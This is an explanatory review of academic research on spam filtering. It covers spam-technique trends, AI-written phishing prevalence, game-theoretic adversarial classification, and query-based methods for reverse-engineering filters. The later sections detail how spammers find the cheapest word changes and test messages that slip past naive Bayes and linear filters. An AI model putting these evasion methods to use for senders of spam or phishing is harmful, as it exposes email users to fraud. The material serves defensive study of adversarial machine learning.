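Calton Pu and Steve Webb's *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006) tracked spam month by month, which can show when a trick appeared or disappeared, as two samples cannot. The study followed 495 SpamAssassin tests, each of which looks for one feature of a message, such as illegal characters in the subject line. The spam came from SpamArchive, a collection donated by users, and averaged about 39,000 messages a month.

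They sorted the tests by how the share of spam matching each one changed over time. Some techniques persisted to the end of the period, some fell to zero or nearly zero, and the rest fluctuated strongly or showed a mixture of trends. In *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), Irwin and Friedman repeated the study on 169,274 messages received in South Africa between 2003 and 2007.

| Trend | Pu and Webb's tests | Tests in the replication |
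|---|---|---|
| Persisted | 64 (13%) | 197 (31%) |
| Died out | 236 (48%) | 316 (51%) |
| Mixed | 195 (39%) | 111 (18%) |

The two studies found similar shares of tests that died out, but the agreement means little because their methods differed. The replication used a newer version of SpamAssassin, which kept only 383 of the 795 tests in the older series. Pu and Webb had not published their exact criteria for classifying tests, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own. They added up each test's month-to-month changes and classified the test as mixed if the total passed a limit. They then scored the remaining tests by how often each one matched, giving the latest months the most weight. A test that matched nothing in the final month could not count as persistent.

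That last rule makes the size of the collection important. The replication had only about 3,400 messages a month. If a technique occurs in one spam in 5,000, a month's sample has about an even chance of missing it, and the technique appears to have died out. With Pu and Webb's 39,000 messages a month, the chance is about 1 in 2,400. The criteria also classed tests that had hardly ever matched any message as "died out".

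Neither set of percentages shows why a technique disappeared. Filters may have made it useless, or spammers may have switched to new mailing software for some other reason.

### The life of one rule

Justin Mason, the SpamAssassin developer, had a better way to check whether spammers reacted to his project. In *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005), on jmason.ie, he chose one successful rule whose history he knew. The rule detected a pattern in the strings that mailing software generates to separate the parts of a message. It matched 17.5 percent of the project's spam from January 2004 to May 2005, and no legitimate mail.

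A contributor proposed the rule on May 15, 2004, and it was in the public source code the next day. The first release containing it came out in mid-September. Matches should have dropped in late May if spammers were reading the source code, or in the autumn if they were testing their mail against releases.

The rule worked about equally well throughout the four months before the release. It then slowly became less effective, but was still catching a good portion of spam the following May. Mason suspected that many spammers used pirated mailing software and couldn't get updates, and that those who could adapt cared more about the filters at AOL, a large internet provider. His evidence for this rule is good, but he chose the rule to show that a very successful one can last, so we can't infer much from it about typical rules.

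### Old filters on new spam

In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues applied the same idea to hundreds of rules. They ran each of six SpamAssassin versions, released between 2002 and 2009, on 2.2 million spams that Bruce Guenter's honeypots had received from 1998 to 2010. They switched off blocklists and other network checks, because nobody could reconstruct what those would have returned years earlier.

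Running every version of SpamAssassin on every year's spam separates changes in the spam from changes in the filter, since the results can be compared across years for one version or across versions for one year. The release dates also show roughly when SpamAssassin began to detect each technique. Pu and Webb had used a single version, so they could see a technique decline but not whether the decline began after the filter started detecting it.

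For each version of the filter, Calais Guerra and colleagues counted how many of the newly added rules the average spam message matched. The number peaked around the year of release and then fell, except for the newest version, which had been out for less than a year. They concluded that spammers noticed when filters detected a tactic and then used it less.

However, the same pattern could appear even if spammers did not respond to the filter. Developers write rules for tricks that are common at the time, so if a trick is popular for two years and then goes out of fashion, a rule against it will match most often around the rule's release. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed equally common tricks that no filter detected. They could not find any because they used SpamAssassin's own rules to identify tricks.

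The version released in January 2007 was the best of the six for more than 65 percent of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30 percent of the spam from 2007. A quick response by spammers would explain the drop. But Guenter also closed his flooded trap address after 2006, and losing that source could have caused the drop by changing the archive's mix of spam.

Spam also sometimes changed before the filter rules credited with causing the change. Pu and Webb found that spammers used HTML to disguise words less and less from the end of 2003. Calais Guerra and colleagues attributed this to rules that first appeared in the 2004 version, but the decline had already begun. Other filters may have caused it, since POPFile was removing HTML comments by 2003.

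Results varied widely by technique. This table shows the share of spam that used some of these techniques before and after the version that introduced the rule for each one.

| Technique | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Message ID that Microsoft Outlook could not have produced | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Sending machine whose name suggests a home connection | 1% | 7% |

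Spammers can stop writing in capitals or fix a badly forged ID far more easily than they can stop using hijacked home computers, which were the cheapest way to send spam. Five of the ten techniques the researchers listed as surviving detection involve the name a sending machine gives when it connects. This suggests that a rule lasts longer if the feature it detects is hard to change, though the growth of networks of hijacked computers would also have made these features more common.

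The researchers also grouped messages by which versions of SpamAssassin caught them. About 41 percent belonged to a group that even the oldest version caught more often than not. Another 36 percent were in a group that the first three versions almost always missed and the last two almost always caught. The second group still made up nearly half of the archive's spam around 2010, three years after SpamAssassin began detecting it. Many spammers were clearly not adjusting to SpamAssassin, either because they didn't know it was catching their mail or because other people's filters still let it through.

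Calais Guerra and colleagues warned against treating spammers as a single opponent who adapts to every new filter. A developer who drops old rules to concentrate on the latest tricks may let older kinds of spam back in, so the researchers suggested combining old and new filters.

### Fifteen years of one archive

Wang and colleagues studied a longer span of Guenter's archive, using 5.1 million spams from 1998 to 2013. A program grouped words that often occurred together into ten topics, which the researchers then named. "Business news" was the most common topic until 2004. After that the leading topic changed more often, and by 2013 it was "account information", which included fake notices from social networks.

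The labels may not all be reliable. One of the most frequent words in June 2008 was "dass", which the researchers took for the name of a fighter plane's defense system. It is also the German word for "that", and it appeared alongside "kinder" and "angst", so the archive had more likely received a batch of German spam than spam on a new subject.

Some of the trends could be responses to filters. Spammers put fewer addresses in the copy fields after 2004, possibly because filters had begun to treat long lists of recipients as suspicious. In a later version of the study, *Is Email Business Dying?* (2014), Wang, Irani and Pu noted that many links in recent spam led to legitimate sites such as Facebook and Google, like the innocent links at Hotmail ten years earlier. But they did not run any filters on the archive, so they could only suggest causes.

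### How fast a filter goes out of date

An operator needs to know how long a trained filter stays useful. Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, trained a filter on one month of a user's mail and tested it on a later month. The area above the ROC curve, a measure of error, was 0.02 percent when the training mail came from the month just before the test. It was five to ten times as large, 0.1 to 0.2 percent, when the training mail was six or seven months old.

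Replacing only the old spam with fresh spam made the filter worse because the spam and ham came from different months, and the filter learned to separate new mail from old, as SpamBayes once had. The error rate jumped when the old ham came from before New Year. Martins da Cruz and Cormack identified the misleading clues by training the filter to tell new messages from old. With those clues removed, mixing spam and ham of different ages could help.

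Legitimate email, or ham, also changes over time, although its writers have no reason to evade a filter. A decline in a filter's accuracy is therefore not, by itself, evidence that spammers have responded to it.

### Spam written by language models

Language models have made it easy to reword a message. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (2025), Hao, Tran and colleagues worked with Barracuda to measure how much malicious email was generated with such models, using messages the company had detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

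The researchers used automatic detectors to identify AI-written spam because they had no record of who or what wrote each message. They assumed that people had written all the spam sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and estimated the false positive rate from the share of those messages that a detector classified as AI-written. They also tested the detectors on emails they had generated with language models.

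By April 2025, AI had written about 51 percent of the spam, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). For business email compromise, in which a criminal typically asks a company's finance chief to transfer money, the share was 14 percent. The researchers treated both figures as minimums, because a detector misses some AI text. The true share can be estimated as

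(share flagged − false positive rate) / (share of AI text detected − false positive rate)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a detector flags 40 percent of messages, wrongly flags 2 percent of human writing and catches 75 percent of AI writing. The true share of AI-written messages is then (0.40 − 0.02)/(0.75 − 0.02), or 52 percent. If newer models write more like people and the detector catches only 60 percent of their text, the same 40 percent implies a true share of 66 percent. Sublime Security, another company that sells email protection, cites a mathematical argument that even the best possible detector gets worse as AI writing becomes more like human writing.

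The comparison with 2022 could also err in the other direction, because the old false positive rate no longer applies if people's own writing has changed since then. The steady rise after ChatGPT's release is strong evidence that spammers adopted language models, but the exact share is less certain. The April 2025 figure is also old for such a fast-moving subject, and Barracuda (2026) was still citing it in February 2026.

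Spammers may have adopted these models for the same reasons as everyone else. Mimecast, which also sells email security, found AI writing increasing in email generally, without singling out malicious messages. The AI-written emails in Barracuda's data were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors, which would help a spammer writing in a foreign language even without filters. But some were reworded copies of the same message, and Barracuda thought attackers were testing which wording attracted the most clicks and got past defenses, which would be a response to filters.

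Barracuda considered it likely that better writing helps AI-written spam get past filters, but its data cannot confirm this because they consist of messages it detected. If AI-written spam were better at escaping detection, the sample would underrepresent it.

Researchers at Teesside University sent test messages instead. For *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*, they wrote 63 phishing emails with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The university reported that 86 percent got past Gmail's filter and 96 percent past Outlook's, while Yahoo blocked 90 percent. Yahoo also marked 58 to 66 percent of legitimate AI-written emails as spam, so much of its high block rate may have come from blocking the test messages regardless of their content.

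These rates are alarming, but they don't isolate the effect of AI writing. A few dozen messages lack the volume and history of complaints that help a large provider recognize a real campaign. To measure the effect of the model's wording, a researcher would have to send matching human-written emails from the same kinds of accounts and compare how many of each arrive.

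## Planning for the spammer's best reply

A filter retrained on recent mail can learn a new trick only after spam using it has arrived. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues proposed calculating the spammer's response in advance. Their method takes an existing filter, works out the easiest way for a spammer to get each message past it, and builds a new filter for the spam that would result.

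### Costs and rewards for both players

Dalvi and colleagues describe the contest as a game. The spammer can change a spam message x into A(x) before sending it, but cannot change legitimate mail. The filter then classifies whatever arrives.

Each player has a utility, a number for how good an outcome is for that player. In the experiments, the filter gained 1 for each correct verdict, lost 1 for each missed spam, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message it blocked. The spammer gained 20 for each spam delivered and nothing otherwise. Each player tries to maximize an average over all mail:

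- Filter: utility of the verdict − cost of measuring the features used
- Spammer: utility of the verdict − W(x, A(x))

The function W(x, A(x)) adds up the costs of all the changes that turn a message x into A(x). These costs can include lost sales as well as effort, since a reworded advertisement may persuade fewer people. The model also includes the cost of measuring features, but the experiments didn't test this part because that cost is almost zero in email.

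Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Dalvi and colleagues stated that one always exists if each way of rewriting a message either costs one unit or is impossible. But finding it requires the exact probability of every possible message, and in general there are far too many strategies to search. With five yes-or-no features, there are 32 possible messages and 2³², or about 4.3 billion, ways to divide them into spam and ham.

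The researchers therefore had the players take turns. The filter starts as ordinary naive Bayes, the spammer finds the best reply to it, and the filter is then changed to best counter that reply. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, call this a "myopic" version of the game. The general question of equilibria stayed open, though Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, later characterized them for a game in which the defender does not know the attacker's objective.

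### The cheapest way past the filter

The utilities determine the filter's threshold. If p is the probability that a message is spam and a false positive has a utility of −10, blocking the message has an expected utility of p − 10(1 − p), and delivering it has an expected utility of (1 − p) − p. Blocking is better when the odds of spam exceed 5.5 to 1. The gap is the message's log-odds of being spam minus the logarithm of 5.5.

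To get a message through, the spammer has to change it enough to bring its score down to the filter's threshold or below. Dalvi and colleagues call the lowest-cost version that does this the "minimum cost camouflage." If its cost is less than the value of delivery, the spammer sends it, and otherwise sends the original.

The invented filter from earlier in this account gives the loan offer a score of 4.5, with a threshold of 3, so the gap is 1.5. Suppose the spammer can replace any of its three words, at these invented costs:

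| Replacement | Old and new weight | Reduction in score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "click" with "visit" | 1.5, 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| "free" with "complimentary" | 1.0, 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| "mortgage" with "loan" | 2.0, 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

Replacing "mortgage" alone would be enough, at a cost of 4. A spammer who always took the largest score reduction per unit of cost would replace "free" and then "mortgage", for a total cost of 5. The lowest-cost solution is to replace "click" and "free", for a total cost of 3. This lowers the score to exactly 3, and the message gets through because the filter blocks only messages that score above 3.

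With three words, anyone can check every combination. With thousands, this is a form of the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses items of different sizes and values to fill a bag. No known method solves every large case quickly and exactly. Dalvi and colleagues round the reductions to whole units and use dynamic programming, which solves small versions of the problem and reuses the answers. Let F(i, w) be the lowest cost of reducing the score by w units using only the first i words. Then F(i, w) is the smaller of

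- F(i − 1, w), which leaves word i alone
- the cost of replacing word i, plus F(i − 1, w − the reduction from word i).

A reduction of zero or less costs nothing, and a positive reduction is impossible when there are no words to change. If a word has several possible replacements, the program compares them all. With units of 0.5, the loan offer needs a reduction of three units:

| Words the spammer may replace | 1 unit | 2 units | 3 units |
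|---|---|---|---|
| click | 2 | impossible | impossible |
| click, free | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| click, free, mortgage | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the second row, replacing "free" costs 1 and provides two units. The remaining unit costs 2, according to the first row, so the total is 3. Adding "mortgage" to the choices doesn't lower the total, because replacing it costs 4.

The time needed grows with the size of the gap and the number of possible replacements. The program can skip messages whose gap is too large to be worth closing. If delivery is worth 20 and no change lowers the score by more than 0.2 per unit of cost, closing a gap larger than 4 would cost the spammer more than delivery is worth. When the spammer can only add words and each costs the same, the program just adds the strongest good words first.

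### Working back to the original spam

Rewriting changes how often each wording occurs in spam, but not how often it occurs in legitimate mail or how much of all mail is spam. The filter therefore has to correct only one probability:

P_A(x′ | spam) = the sum of P(x | spam) over every original x that the spammer would turn into x′

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unchanged, either because it already passes the filter or because disguising it would not be worthwhile.

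Suppose the filter receives a message with the words "visit", "complimentary" and "mortgage". This table gives invented frequencies for the spams that could have produced that message.

| Original words | Spams per million messages |
|---|---|
| visit, complimentary, mortgage | 11 |
| click, complimentary, mortgage | 22 |
| visit, free, mortgage | 33 |
| click, free, mortgage | 66 |

If 2 legitimate messages per million have the received wording, ordinary naive Bayes compares 11 with 2. Those odds of 5.5 to 1 are not above the limit, so the message gets through. The new filter adds all four rows and compares 132 with 2, which gives odds of 66 to 1, so it blocks the message.

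A received message could have a huge number of possible originals, but two results narrow the search. First, undoing any one of the spammer's changes must make the message look like spam again, because otherwise the spammer could have skipped that change. Second, if the message is the cheapest disguise for an original that differs from it in several ways, it is also the cheapest disguise for originals that differ from it in only some of those ways.

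The filter can therefore start by undoing one change at a time, then check only combinations of the changes that pass this test. In the example, the two originals with a single change bring the total to 66 spams, or odds of 33 to 1, which is enough to block the message without checking the last row. Dalvi and colleagues found that this shortcut worked well in practice.

The same reasoning can make the filter deliver messages it used to block. The letter from the recipient's bank contained "click", "free" and "mortgage", so the original filter in the example wrongly blocked it. The new filter would deliver it, because a spammer would have replaced two of those words.

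The filter would also deliver the original loan offer from a spammer who hadn't bothered to disguise it, because the formula assigns such a spam a probability of zero. Calais Guerra and colleagues found that many real spammers did not adjust to the filters that caught them. An operator therefore could not safely use this filter alone.

### Results on Ling-Spam

Dalvi and colleagues used Ling-Spam, which has 481 spams, and a second collection with 789 spams and 642 legitimate messages about conferences and jobs. They tested three kinds of rewriting. The spammer could add up to 20 words, add words totaling up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms from the WordNet database.

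The table shows the errors on Ling-Spam when a false positive had a penalty of 10. Each cell gives the number of missed spams, then the number of blocked legitimate messages.

| Spammer's changes | Ordinary naive Bayes | Filter that expects the changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94, 2 | Not reported |
| Added words, limited by number | 481, 2 | 93, 0 |
| Added words, limited by length | 477, 2 | 94, 0 |
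| Synonyms | 408, 2 | 164, 1 |

Adding twenty well-chosen words was enough to get every spam past the ordinary filter. The new filter undid almost all of the damage and produced no false positives. Average utility per message, calculated from these counts, fell from 0.93 to 0.66 when the spammer added words, then rose to 0.94 with the new filter. The ordinary filter still scored 0.66 without catching any spam because five-sixths of the messages were legitimate. On the second collection, where most messages were spam, its average utility fell below zero.

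Replacing words with synonyms hurt the ordinary filter less than adding words did, but the new filter recovered less of the lost performance. This may be because added words leave the original sales talk in place, while synonyms replace some of it.

Raising the penalty for a false positive to 1,000 made both filters less likely to block a message. Ordinary naive Bayes then missed 165 unmodified spams. The new filter missed 164 spams with added words and again blocked no legitimate messages.

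Dalvi and colleagues said false positives fell because the filter accounts for how rarely spammers send a message unaltered. The explanation fits the formula, but a drop from two false positives to none is too small to show how large the benefit would be in practice. Good words are also unusually easy to find in Ling-Spam, since almost any linguistics term would work.

The recovery was near-perfect mainly because the simulated spammer behaved exactly as the filter's model predicted. These results show that the calculation works when the model of the spammer is correct, but not how well it would work against real spammers.

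The filter's part of the method took under 5 milliseconds per message, which was fast enough to use. In another test, the researchers trained both filters on Ling-Spam and ran them on the second collection. The filters performed only marginally worse than when trained on the second collection, which suggests that the method can tolerate some ordinary change in the mail.

### When both sides keep moving

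Dalvi and colleagues also extended the game to more than a dozen rounds on Ling-Spam, with a spammer who could add words. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes copy of the current filter on that filter's classifications and planned the next attack against the copy. The researchers then adjusted the filter to counter that attack. The copies performed about as well as the filters they imitated.

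The filter that accounted for the changes did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but the two players never reached an equilibrium. The filter's average utility alternated between two values because the weights of the good words kept rising and falling.

Lowd's slides, *Adversarial Statistical Relational AI*, show how this starts. A spammer adds "Eugene" and "Oregon", each with a weight of −1.0, to a message, lowering its score from 2.5 to 0.5, below the spam threshold of 1.0. Retraining halves those two weights and raises the weights of the message's two original words by 0.5 each, so the padded spam scores 2.5 again.

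In the repeated game, the spammer then switched to other good words. Once the old ones disappeared from spam, the next round of training made them count as signs of legitimate mail again, and the spammer went back to them. This happened partly because each new naive Bayes model was trained only on the latest round. Keeping older attacks in the training data would make the filter less likely to reverse itself this way, though the researchers did not test this.

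### What the filter has to know about the spammer

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The spammer knows the filter's features, weights and threshold, and the filter knows the spammer's costs and rewards.
- The filter learned its original weights from mail that no spammer had tampered with.
- The spammer believes the filter is still ordinary naive Bayes.
- The spammer always makes the cheapest set of changes that works.
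- Changing a feature in two steps never costs less than changing it directly.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected to the first assumption, that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the filter. They wrote that this was "rarely true in practice", because attackers have to learn about a filter from prior knowledge, observation and experiments. They then studied an attacker who starts with little knowledge and sends test messages.

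A spammer with less knowledge isn't necessarily easier to catch, because the filter relies on the spammer choosing the disguise that takes the least effort. One who guesses at good words may choose a different disguise, which the filter doesn't recognize. Overestimating the attacker is therefore not always safe here, though it is often a sensible precaution in security.

The filter's designers also need to know how much of a burden each change is to the spammer, which is hard to observe. In *Adversarial classification*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when a filter is built on wrong assumptions about the spammer. They used 4,601 emails, described by 54 words, and simulated spammers who could add one word. One filter used a single value for how likely the spammer thought each message was to be blocked, and the other used a range of values. The two filters did about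 equally well when the single value was nearly right. As the spammer's beliefs moved further from that value, the first filter became less accurate, while the second still classified more than 87 percent of messages correctly.

The assumption that the spammer doesn't know the filter has changed is harder to defend, because spammers would eventually notice that their disguises had stopped working. In the loan example, a spammer could respond by replacing all three words at a cost of 7, well below the 20 that delivery is worth. The score would fall to 1.5, and undoing any one replacement would leave it at 3 or below. Under the filter's assumptions, no spammer would have needed those changes, so it would add no originals and let the message through.

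In *Wild Patterns*, a history of research on attacks against machine learning, Biggio and Roli (2017) also argue, more generally, that testing a classifier against only the smallest changes that fool it can make it seem safer than it is. An attacker, they argue, will usually want to be well past the decision boundary.

The assumption of clean training data rules out poisoning. An operator who retrains on incoming mail could satisfy this assumption only by keeping a trusted set of older messages, which would gradually go out of date.

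Dalvi and colleagues acknowledged many of these limits. They thought each player could usually guess the other's costs roughly, but left imprecise knowledge for future work, along with opponents who act suboptimally, several spammers at once, and attackers who want to cause false positives. They called the paper a first step and did not expect complete automation ever to be possible. People would still have to add new features when spammers found tricks outside the model, such as putting the text in a picture.

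### Was this the first systematic treatment?

Dalvi and colleagues wrote that other researchers had noticed adaptive opponents but that, to their knowledge, "no systematic approach" existed. Biggio and Roli later called Dalvi and colleagues' paper "the very first, seminal work" in adversarial machine learning. They were mainly correcting a belief that the field began in 2014, when researchers drew wide attention to how tiny changes to images can fool neural networks.

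Theorists had studied learning with an opponent much earlier. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993, after an earlier conference version), Kearns and Li credited Leslie Valiant with starting this work in 1985. In their model, each training example has a fixed chance β of coming from an adversary who can supply anything, has unlimited computing power, and knows what the learner is trying to learn.

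*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) reports that Kearns and Li proved such an adversary can in general prevent a learner from reaching an error rate of ε if the adversary's share, β, is at least ε/(1 + ε). For example, a learner can be guaranteed to reach an error rate of 5 percent only if the adversary's share is below about 4.8 percent. Researchers still study this model, as in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025).

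Kearns and Li's work was systematic, but it dealt with poisoning, in which the adversary corrupts training examples, and the learner was then tested on untouched ones. Dalvi and colleagues studied evasion. Their model also penalizes the spammer for each change, whereas Kearns and Li limit their adversary only by the share of examples it controls.

Evasion has earlier examples too. Barreno and colleagues describe two groups, Tan and colleagues and Wagner and Soto, who in 2002 hid computer attacks from detectors that look for unusual sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. Wagner and Soto also developed a general method for checking whether a detector could be evaded this way. Biggio and Roli themselves mention earlier work by Matsumoto and colleagues, who fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingers. Graham-Cumming presented his search for good words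 in January 2004, seven months before Dalvi and colleagues' paper appeared.

None of this earlier work calculated both an attacker's easiest way past a trained classifier and the classifier's best reply, so the claim to be first is correct in that narrower sense. Biggio and Roli's version of the claim is too broad, because they count poisoning as part of adversarial machine learning, and Valiant's work on malicious errors came 19 years earlier.

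## Counting the test messages needed to get past a filter

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek asked how many test messages a spammer who doesn't know a filter's weights would need to send to find small changes that would get a spam message past it.

### The cheapest message that gets through

The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts. In each query, the attacker chooses any message and learns only whether the filter blocks it. The attacker also has a cost function a(x), which assigns each message x a number of zero or more. Lowd and Meek concentrated on linear costs:

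a(x) = a₁|x₁ − b₁| + … + aₙ|xₙ − bₙ|

Here b is the message the spammer would most like to send, n is the number of features, and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name, for example, would have a higher cost than removing most other words. If every aᵢ is 1, the costs are uniform, and the cost of a message is the number of words the spammer has added, removed or disguised.

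The minimal adversarial cost (MAC) is the lowest cost of any message the filter accepts. For the invented filter and the loan offer, the MAC under uniform costs is 1, because adding the single word "meeting" lowers the score from 4.5 to 2.0, below the threshold of 3.

A set of classifiers is ACRE (adversarial classifier reverse engineering) learnable under a set of cost functions if one algorithm can find an accepted message at the minimal adversarial cost (MAC) for every classifier and cost function in those sets. The number of queries may grow only as a polynomial in the number of features n, the length of the classifier's description and the length of the two starting messages. A set is ACRE k-learnable if the algorithm always finds an accepted message that costs at most k times the MAC. With 50 features, a polynomial such as n³ gives 125,000 queries, whereas trying all 2⁵⁰ combinations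 of words would take about 10¹⁵.

Standard theories of learning require a copy of the classifier that agrees with the original on most messages drawn from some distribution. Lowd and Meek's attacker needs only one message, and the attacker's own cost function determines how good it is. If all messages have the same cost, the accepted starting message is already optimal, so the attacker needs no queries.

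In other cases, the attacker's goal is harder than copying the filter accurately. Suppose a filter accepts only two of all possible messages, and the attacker starts with the one less useful to them. A copy that accepts only that message would be wrong about a single message, but to find the more useful one, the attacker would need a lucky guess or an exhaustive search.

### Measuring weights with line searches

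Suppose first that every feature can take any value, positive or negative. The attacker can then measure the weights of a linear classifier.

1. Change the blocked message into the accepted one, feature by feature, until the verdict changes, as in the search for good words. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. This takes at most n queries.
2. Treat that weight as 1 or −1. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no verdict, so only their relative sizes matter.
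3. Adjust the same feature by repeated halving until the filter accepts the message but its score is almost at the threshold. Then move the feature one more unit in the safe direction, which puts the score almost exactly 1 below the threshold.
4. Change each other feature in growing steps until the filter blocks the message, then find the crossing point by halving. If the feature had to change by d, the size of its weight is 1/d.

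The fourth step is a line search. In the invented filter, "mortgage" has a weight of 2.0 and "click" 1.5, so if the weight of "mortgage" is rescaled to 1, the weight of "click" becomes 0.75. The attacker would find this number by raising "click" until the message reaches the threshold, which takes an increase of 1.33, and then dividing 1 by 1.33. Each extra digit of precision takes only a few more queries per feature.

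Once the attacker has the weights, changing one feature is enough. Each unit of cost put into feature i moves the score by |wᵢ|/aᵢ, where wᵢ is the feature's weight and aᵢ is the cost of changing it by one unit. The feature with the highest ratio is the best one to change, however far it has to move. Suppose the spammer can change only the loan offer's three words, and one unit of change costs 2 for "click", 1 for "free" and 4 for "mortgage". Each unit of cost then lowers the score by 0.75 for "click", 1.0 for "free" and 0.5 for "mortgage". The spammer can close the gap of 1.5 at the lowest cost, 1.5, by lowering "free" by 1.5.

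Lowd and Meek proved that linear classifiers with continuous features are ACRE (1 + ε)-learnable under linear costs. This means an attacker can get within 1 percent of the lowest cost, or closer with more queries. But word counts in an email must be whole numbers and can't fall below zero, so a spammer can remove "free" only once from a loan offer that contains it once.

### When words are only present or absent

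The Hotmail filters that Lowd and Meek attacked recorded only whether a message contained a word, so an attacker can't keep increasing a feature's value until the verdict changes. A word's weight affects the verdict only if some combination of other words brings the score close enough to the threshold.

Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether such a combination exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. Suppose three words have weights of 3, 5 and 9, a fourth has a weight of 0.5, and the threshold is 10. The first three can add up to 0, 3, 5, 8, 9, 12, 14 or 17. The fourth word never changes the verdict, because it could do so only if the others added up to exactly 10. If the threshold is 12, the filter accepts a message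 with the words worth 3 and 9 but blocks it when the fourth word is added. Anyone who could always tell whether the fourth word matters could therefore solve the subset-sum problem.

This gives the filter little protection, because a word that never changes the verdict is of no use to the spammer either. Lowd and Meek's algorithm doesn't try to learn every weight. It starts with the accepted message and lists all the ways in which it differs from the spammer's ideal message. It then makes two kinds of changes for as long as the filter keeps accepting the result:

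- undo one of the differences
- replace two of the differences with a single new one.

Each successful step reduces the number of changed words by 1. Suppose the spammer has to lower the score by 10, and the best solution is to add two words worth 5 each. The search may arrive at three words worth 4, 3 and 3. Removing any of them leaves a reduction of at most 7. Replacing the two weakest words with one worth 5 gives only 4 + 5 = 9, and the other swaps do worse. The search therefore stops at three words, 1.5 times the optimum.

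The search can't stop at a message that uses more than twice as many words as the best solution. Suppose it has reached a message with five words worth 2 each. Replacing two of them with a word worth 5 gives 2 + 2 + 2 + 5 = 11 with one fewer word, so the search continues. In general, if the best solution closes a gap G with m words, its strongest word is worth at least G/m. Suppose the current message uses more than 2m words and none can be removed. Leaving out one word brings the total below G, and the remaining words contain at least m pairs, so at least one pair is worth less than G/m. The strongest word from the best solution can replace that pair. The full proof also handles the case where the message already contains that word. Linear classifiers with yes-or-no features are therefore ACRE 2-learnable, but the proof covers only uniform costs.

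### Testing the search on Hotmail's filters

Lowd and Meek ran the search against their naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters. The attacker could change only words from one of three lists: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most common English words in the training mail, or 1,000 random English words. They ran each combination of filter and list 1,000 times.

| Word list | Filter | Median cost in words | Median cost ÷ MAC | Median queries | Most queries |
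|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Common | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Common | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Random | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Random | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

In every setting, the median number of words used was within 17 percent of the minimum, and the worst result was 1.5 times the minimum. The short lists cut the number of queries by about 90 percent or more but required a few extra words.

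The researchers had to reduce the number of queries the algorithm made to get these numbers. A message with 20 changes contains 190 pairs, and trying all 23,000 dictionary words as replacements for each pair would take over 4 million queries. They instead divided the changes into 10 pairs, at least one of which must be average or worse. They also had the program record failed changes so that it would not repeat them.

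The medians exclude runs in which the attacker couldn't find even one word that changed the verdict, because features outside the message body decided it. These made up 16.3 percent of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6 percent of the maximum entropy runs. If they count as failures, the attack on the maximum entropy filter using the dictionary came within 17 percent of the optimum in a little over a third of all runs, rather than half. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could usually find such a word after changing the subject line or choosing a different pair of messages.

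Sending 261,000 messages would cost between $8 and $52 at the prices Graham and Garfinkel reported. Lowd and Meek called the number of queries reasonable on their conference poster and suggested running the queries in parallel. They designed the algorithm to make the proof simple, and their good-word searches against the same filters took far fewer queries.

### Filters with curved boundaries

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the results for continuous features to some nonlinear filters. The extended results apply if either the blocked messages or the accepted ones form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. For example, a detector that accepts everything within a certain distance of a normal example has a convex accepted region, and a filter that blocks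 a message only when several linear scores are all too high has a convex blocked region.

Suppose the blocked region is convex. With two features and linear costs, the messages that cost at most C form a diamond around the spammer's ideal message. With n features, the shape has 2n corners, each of which differs from the ideal message in only one feature. If the filter blocks every corner, convexity means it also blocks every message that costs C or less. If it accepts a corner, the minimal adversarial cost (MAC) is at most C. The attacker can therefore search for the MAC by testing corners at different values of C, without learning the whole boundary. Learning the boundary of a convex region can take exponentially many queries in general.

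For example, suppose the attacker knows that the minimal adversarial cost (MAC) lies between 1 and 16, and wants a message whose cost is within 10 percent of it. The attacker first tests messages at a cost of 4, the geometric mean of 1 and 16. Each round of tests reduces the ratio between the upper and lower limits to its square root, so the ratio falls from 16 to 4, 2, 1.41, 1.19 and 1.09 in five rounds. With 1,000 features and up to 2,000 corners to test per round, the search needs at most 10,000 queries.

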